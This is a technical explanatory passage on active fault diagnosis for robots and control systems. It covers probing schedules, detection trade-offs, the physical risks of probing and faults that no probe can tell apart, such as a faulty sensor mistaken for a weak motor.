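In simulations of a Mars satellite with reduced torque about one axis, diagnosis from the normal control signals failed in more than 45% of trials, even with long records. Active inputs reduced failures rapidly, but less rapidly when Kong and colleagues limited them to half strength. Their method can also reject every fault on its list. In a simulated water-tank system where 20% of faults were not on the list, the failure rate was 20% without the safeguards that allow this. EG-MPT has no "none of these" option, so it may identify the wrong mechanism when a fault is unfamiliar.

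DARLING, the detector that inserts episodes of random actions, uses forced exploration, which requires no list of faults or library of probes. But the two-room robot would switch from the right room in only 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of DARLING's one-step probing episodes, whereas it would always do so in a targeted probe.

Gerogiannis and colleagues set the share of probing episodes after k − 1 restarts to √(kSAH) / (2√T log² T), so that the total regret from probing stays within their bound. For the two-room robot over 50,000 one-step episodes, with natural logarithms, this gives one probing episode in about 26,000, or two in the whole run. The formula is a reasonable guide to how probing should scale in long runs, but in such a small problem it schedules so little probing that the robot would almost certainly miss the worn gear.

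### The cost and danger of probing

If the two-room robot's gear is sound, a probe from the right room lowers its expected reward by 0.9, because the robot usually ends up in the left room. Probing once every 100 episodes would therefore lower expected reward by 0.009 per episode and detect the worn gear after about 670 episodes. Probing half as often would halve this loss and double the delay in detection.

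The value of probing depends on what the owner would do with the result. Suppose the owner will soon give reward for the left room and could use another robot that earns 0.85 there. If the chance of a worn gear is 0.1, knowing for certain whether the gear is worn raises the expected reward by 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.79) = 0.006 per episode. One probe loses 0.84 in reward on average, so even a conclusive probe would make up that loss only after 140 episodes of the new task. If there were no other robot, the diagnosis would have no value, since switching from the right room would still be the best action.

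A well-chosen probe can reveal a change much sooner. In one example from *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024), the time to detect the same fault ranged from one step to more than 42, depending on which constant input was used. Stronger probes also give clearer responses, but with diminishing benefits. When Nguyen and Huynh raised the pulse amplitude from 0.10 to 0.25, the mean error in estimated effectiveness fell from 0.258 to 0.193 and the return on affected tasks rose from 0.889 to 0.925. At 0.35, the error fell to 0.178, but the return barely changed, at 0.926.

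None of these figures includes the harm a probe might do. EG-MPT's penalty of 0.01 per step is the same whether an arm is in an empty room or next to a person. A car that tests its brakes in traffic may cause an accident. Random actions are even harder to justify on such a machine, because nobody has checked the resulting movements in advance. Small pulses at safe moments reduce the danger, and in one satellite trial Kong and colleagues found that active diagnosis left the satellite's orientation close to its usual course. But using only safe probes can leave a fault undetected, as when a wrist passes every test with an empty hand but fails under load.

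Nguyen and Huynh say their limits on return are empirical, not formal safety guarantees. They recommend combining the method with physical constraints, independent monitoring and human oversight.

### Changes that no probe can separate

A dormant change is invisible under one policy, so a different policy may expose it. But some pairs of explanations predict the same data under every policy the agent could follow. The mirrored camera and its alternative, a changed starting room and reward rule, are one such pair. Kong and colleagues call the permitted inputs "degenerate" if every input gives the same average separation between hypotheses. If two hypotheses make identical predictions for every input, that average is always zero. Gerogiannis and colleagues note a similar limit for environments with linear structure, where a change can be invisible to every algorithm if the available states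 and actions don't cover all the directions in which the environment can vary.

Another case is more dangerous because it can make the correction itself wrong. Suppose the wrist's sensor reports k times the true angle, so a command a produces a reading of k × g × a. Probes can determine k × g, but not k and g separately. A reading of 5° after a 10° command could mean that the motor has lost half its effectiveness or that the sensor reports half the true angle. If EG-MPT's list of faults included only actuators, it would attribute the error to the motor and eventually double the command. With a weak motor, this restores the intended 10°. With a faulty sensor, the wrist turns by 20° while the reading shows 10°, so the repair would appear to have worked in the robot's own data. Measuring the wrist's angle with a separate instrument before applying the correction would distinguish the two faults.
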